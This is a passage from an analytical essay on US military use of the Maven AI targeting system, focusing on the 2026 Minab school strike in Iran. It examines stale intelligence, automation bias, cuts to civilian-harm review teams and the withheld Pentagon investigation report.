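| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths roughly tripled, but the number of strikes also more than doubled. If the average strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19.

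The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance. If the shares were about 14% and 20%, the difference was six percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points.

A change in the rules for strikes is a strong alternative explanation for both increases. In March 2017 President Trump declared Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that US forces had previously needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, and afterwards needed only reasonable certainty. The declaration came nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period covers about 15 months under the stricter standard and nine under the looser one. Splitting the strikes at both dates would help separate the effects of the two changes, although the nine months in between may contain too few strikes to support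 a firm conclusion.

Shabibi finds no evidence that the software reduced harm, and the figures support that. The figures also do not show that it increased harm, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. They contain even less information about human review. Nobody outside the military knows which targets Maven flagged in Somalia, which ones officers rejected, or how long officers spent reviewing them.

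In Syria in October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two of them died, and the third, a father of five called Barakat, lost his right arm. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but that could not establish whether the men inside were a threat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

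The military may not know which strikes its software helped with. Airwars reports that in February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said machine learning had helped identify the targets of a series of strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that Central Command later said it “did not know” what role, if any, AI had played. Without a record of which targets its software proposed, a command cannot compare them with the ones its analysts found, so it cannot learn which need more checking.

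### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. Some early counts were higher.

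Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found the school to be “the intended point of impact”. The missiles therefore hit the building they were aimed at, and the fatal mistake came before launch, when the people preparing the strike took the school for a military building.

In September 2026, Bloomberg published the fullest account of that mistake, which the Los Angeles Times also ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The account's main sources are officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously and did not share everything they knew. They describe a series of missed chances to stop the strike rather than a single disastrous decision.

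The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The main US targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. But walls and separate entrances seem to have divided the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

One US analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system that was not connected to the main database, and the target package never included them. The analyst may not have realised that the site was now a school, but even a note that it had changed would have given a planner a reason to look again.

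The people who later prepared the strike also used old images. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old and did not show the school. But seven-year-old imagery in February 2026 would date from about 2019, when the walls and play markings were already there. Perhaps the imagery was older than reported, or perhaps it showed the changes and nobody recognised them. Newer imagery would help in the first case, but not if an analyst mistook a playground for a parade ground.

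A quick check might also have confirmed the wrong label, because there was a real base next door. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts the school less than 100 yards from a long-standing IRGC naval installation. In May, Admiral Cooper told Congress that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base. Even if the base was active, an officer who confirmed only that there was an IRGC site at roughly those coordinates would still have needed to check what each building was for.

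In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Staff fed the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and checking how they fitted the operation's objectives. The officials cited in the Los Angeles Times said Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. That figure covers preparing lists and does not show how long anyone spent reviewing the school. But people who assemble a list by hand sometimes notice that an entry looks odd, and they have little chance to do so in several minutes.

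No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. The Pentagon had built up teams of these specialists after an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in a case of mistaken identity. Their work included mapping where civilians were and suggesting less dangerous ways to strike. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut several of these teams by about 90%, to a total of fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The command also chose not to involve the team in planning. Reviews by these specialists were not mandatory, but they had become routine in recent years.

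It is hard to know how much difference the full team would have made. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials say the policies the administration scrapped would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. But Bloomberg says it is unclear whether the usual checks would have raised questions about the Minab site. Workload is one reason for caution. If each review took an hour, ten people working ten hours a day would need ten days to review 1,000 targets, and one person would need 100. Even the old team would probably have had to choose which sites to examine, and it might not have prioritized one listed as a naval facility.

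Analysts, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders normally see a target before launch, but they may all have missed the error because they relied on the same database entry. Five reviewers who each independently catch half of the errors would together miss only about 3% (0.5⁵), but if all five read the same false entry and check nothing else, none of them will catch it. The crew that fires a Tomahawk is last in the chain and too far away to see the building, so they cannot notice children in the yard and abort.

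### A warning that never came

Lavender inferred from patterns in data that particular men in Gaza were militants, and officers accepted the inference. The false information about the Minab site came from people, who had classified it as an IRGC facility years earlier, when that was apparently true, and the entry stayed in the database after it stopped being true. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that nobody has shown publicly that software decided by itself to attack the school.

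According to the officials, some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Maven evidently raised no warning that stopped the strike, so those personnel had a reason to treat the entry as current. They missed a problem because the software did not flag it, which is an error of omission. Nobody has publicly explained where the expectation came from.

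Some invented numbers show how much this expectation can matter. Suppose a list has 1,000 old entries, and ten of them describe sites that have since become civilian. If the software flags 90% of such sites and raises no false alarms, about one bad entry remains unflagged, and an entry without a flag has only about a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the software does not check for stale entries, all ten remain unflagged and the chance is still 1%. An unflagged entry would look the same to an officer in both cases, so the officer has to know what the software checks.

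Maven may also have contributed to an error of commission. The Washington Post reported in March that the system was generating and ranking targets for the Iran campaign, according to The New Indian Express. If it ranked the Minab site highly, officers acted on wrong advice about what to hit first. But the ranking would have depended on the false label. An officer who questioned only the rank might have delayed the strike, but the target would still have been a school.

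In Skitka's experiment, briefing participants on automation bias did not reduce errors of omission. A course that teaches officers to doubt Maven's recommendations might therefore do little to prevent another strike like the one in Minab.

### Whether people or software were to blame

Six months before Bloomberg's investigation, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave a different explanation in Semafor. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. US personnel had missed changes in satellite images, and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more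 information than people can.

Both accounts trace the mistake to old intelligence that people had failed to update, but they differ over whether reliance on software was one reason nobody corrected it before the strike. Bloomberg has the better evidence on that question because its sources worked on the investigation, whereas much of what Semafor's sources describe is how such a target would normally be handled. Bloomberg's sources could still have their own reasons to emphasise the software or the staff cuts. Outsiders cannot check how strongly the investigators criticised either until the Pentagon publishes the report.

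Albergotti's claim that AI could have prevented the strike is plausible but depends on someone having requested an AI review of the target. Albergotti says human reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any with anomalies for further review by computer vision, which can compare satellite images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone requested this for Minab, and a reviewer who had only an old image would have had little reason to.

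The two accounts suggest a gap between the checks. Some of the staff expected the software to tell them if the intelligence was out of date, but the software that compares images started work only if a person was already suspicious. Everyone could have followed normal practice without anyone comparing an old image of the school with a new one. If that is what happened, the failure was in how the command had divided the work between people and AI, rather than in either one alone.

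A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for “identifying intelligence deficiencies”, and that nothing showed that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

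Palantir's defence is reasonable as far as the database entry goes. The company did not classify the site, and software can work as specified and still pass on a false record. But an officer reviewing a target is unlikely to have read the contract. If Palantir and Central Command never clearly told users that Maven did not check for outdated intelligence, both were partly responsible for the misunderstanding, whoever owned the data. Palantir also has former senior US officers working inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, so the two organisations had many opportunities to discuss this.

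The claim that a language model drafted legal justifications for strikes during the war has much weaker support than the account of the database entry, and officials' public statements about Minab do not appear to confirm it. Albergotti describes a narrower role, in which models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for Maven, and military lawyers scrutinise Central Command's target list. If a model did draft such justifications, it would matter whether the lawyers checked the facts independently, because a model given a file that listed the school as an IRGC facility could write a well-reasoned argument for attacking it from that false premise.

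### Software that re-checks old intelligence

After the strike, Palantir added a tool to Maven for checking targets. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tool rechecks the intelligence behind a target, looks for facts that would rule the target out, and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Some of the staff had thought Maven already did roughly this. Bloomberg's source said the tool had already caught some anomalies.

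This is a sensible response because computers are good at comparing thousands of entries with newer images. It also supports Semafor's point that software could have helped. But "some anomalies" is too vague to show what share of errors the tool catches. The number of false alarms also matters, because staff who get 50 a day will start to ignore them.

Whether the tool makes strikes safer also depends on whether staff keep checking entries themselves. Suppose that staff currently catch half of all stale entries and the tool catches 70%. If staff keep checking, and their misses are unrelated to the tool's, only 15% of stale entries get past both. If staff stop checking, 30% get past, which is still better than the original 50%. But if the tool catches only 40% and staff stop checking, 60% get past, which is worse than before. A commander therefore needs to know the tool's catch rate before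 letting it replace staff checks.

The tool can find a contradiction only in data it can reach. If the 2019 analyst's remarks are still in a system that isn't connected to Maven, a program that searches Maven's data would miss them, as the staff did. Connecting the two systems might have helped more at Minab than better software.

Testing the tool would be fairly easy compared with testing human reviewers. The military must know of hundreds of former bases that are now housing estates, warehouses or parks. A test team could restore the old entries for 100 of them in a copy of the database, mix them with entries for active bases, and count how many of the old entries the tool flags. It could then give the same mix to officers, half with the tool and half without, to see whether officers who have the tool stop checking for themselves.

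### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't measure how long people spent reviewing each target, because they can review targets long before forces attack them.

The Minab complex would have been a deliberate target, probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, according to Albergotti. Analysts reviewing 1,000 sites over ten years would cover about two a week. Because a force can spend years examining fixed sites and then strike them all in one night, the number of strikes on the first day is weak evidence of hurried review. The number of strikes becomes better evidence later in a war, as forces run out of prepared targets and attack ones they have only just found.

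A target that analysts reviewed carefully years ago may no longer be valid. Suppose that one military site in 1,000 turns civilian each year. After ten years without another check, about ten entries on a list of 1,000 would be wrong, however thoroughly analysts had examined them at the start. If analysts had re-checked every site within the past year, at most about one would be wrong. For a list like this, the time available for the last check matters most.

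If the last check, comparing a recent image with an old one, took half an hour per site, 50 analysts could check 1,000 sites in one ten-hour day. That would fit into the 24 to 48 hours that Semafor's sources describe, and US intelligence has far more than 50 analysts. Difficult sites would take longer, and some might have no recent image. Still, this estimate suggests that analysts could have had time to identify the school.

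The time pressure was also largely self-imposed. NDTV reports that Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack without time to plan. The school in Minab and the base beside it were fixed sites. Delaying the strike by a day might have lost some surprise, but the staff could have left a doubtful site off the first day's list and kept the rest of the plan.

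The UN mission concluded that the United States had failed at Minab in its legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as was another that day in Lamerd, where tungsten pellets killed 22 people. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. But the finding about verification is easier to defend than it would be for a mistake made under fire, because the school had operated openly for years.

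The Minab school strike is not enough to judge how well the US reviewed its whole target list. If the school was the only wrong target among 1,000, the final error rate was 0.1%, but reviewers might have removed 50 other bad entries before the war, or none. The Pentagon has not published how many they removed, and investigators outside Iran may not know about every mistaken strike.

### Congress and the unreleased report

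On 11 March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described a preliminary Pentagon finding that a US "targeting error" had led to the attack on the school. The next day, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth asking what role AI, including Maven, had played in selecting the site. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly because the investigation was still under way. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review.

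By the time of the Lantos commission's hearing on 16 September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Military Times. Mysyshyn's argument that an approver needs information, time and the ability to challenge a recommendation fits Minab well, though the main problem there seems to have been information. The approvers may have had enough time to refuse the target, and they presumably had the authority, but nothing they were shown seems to have indicated that the building was a school. A minimum review time would not have helped unless someone had used it to look at a newer image.

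The hearing could not settle these questions without the Pentagon's findings. In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon personnel that the report would not come out before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delays “disgraceful”. On 8 October, more than 70 Democrats in Congress had asked Hegseth to explain civilian casualties in Iran, according to 24sata's *Pentagon nakon izbora sprema izviješće o napadu na školu u Iranu*. Pressure also came from a Republican congressman, Thomas Massie, who introduced a resolution in September to impeach Hegseth, citing the school strike and the dismantling of civilian-harm teams.

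The investigation appears not to have been made public by mid-November. Outsiders still know about it only through leaks, which are a poor basis for deciding how much of the failure to attribute to Maven. A full report could establish who last looked at the site, which image they used, what Maven displayed, and why some personnel expected a warning.

The House version of the annual defence bill includes a provision from Representative Sara Jacobs that would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing the investigation. In October, a Pentagon official described the investigation as still ongoing. The public might not see the report under the House provision. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the report's release, along with that of other civilian-harm investigations.
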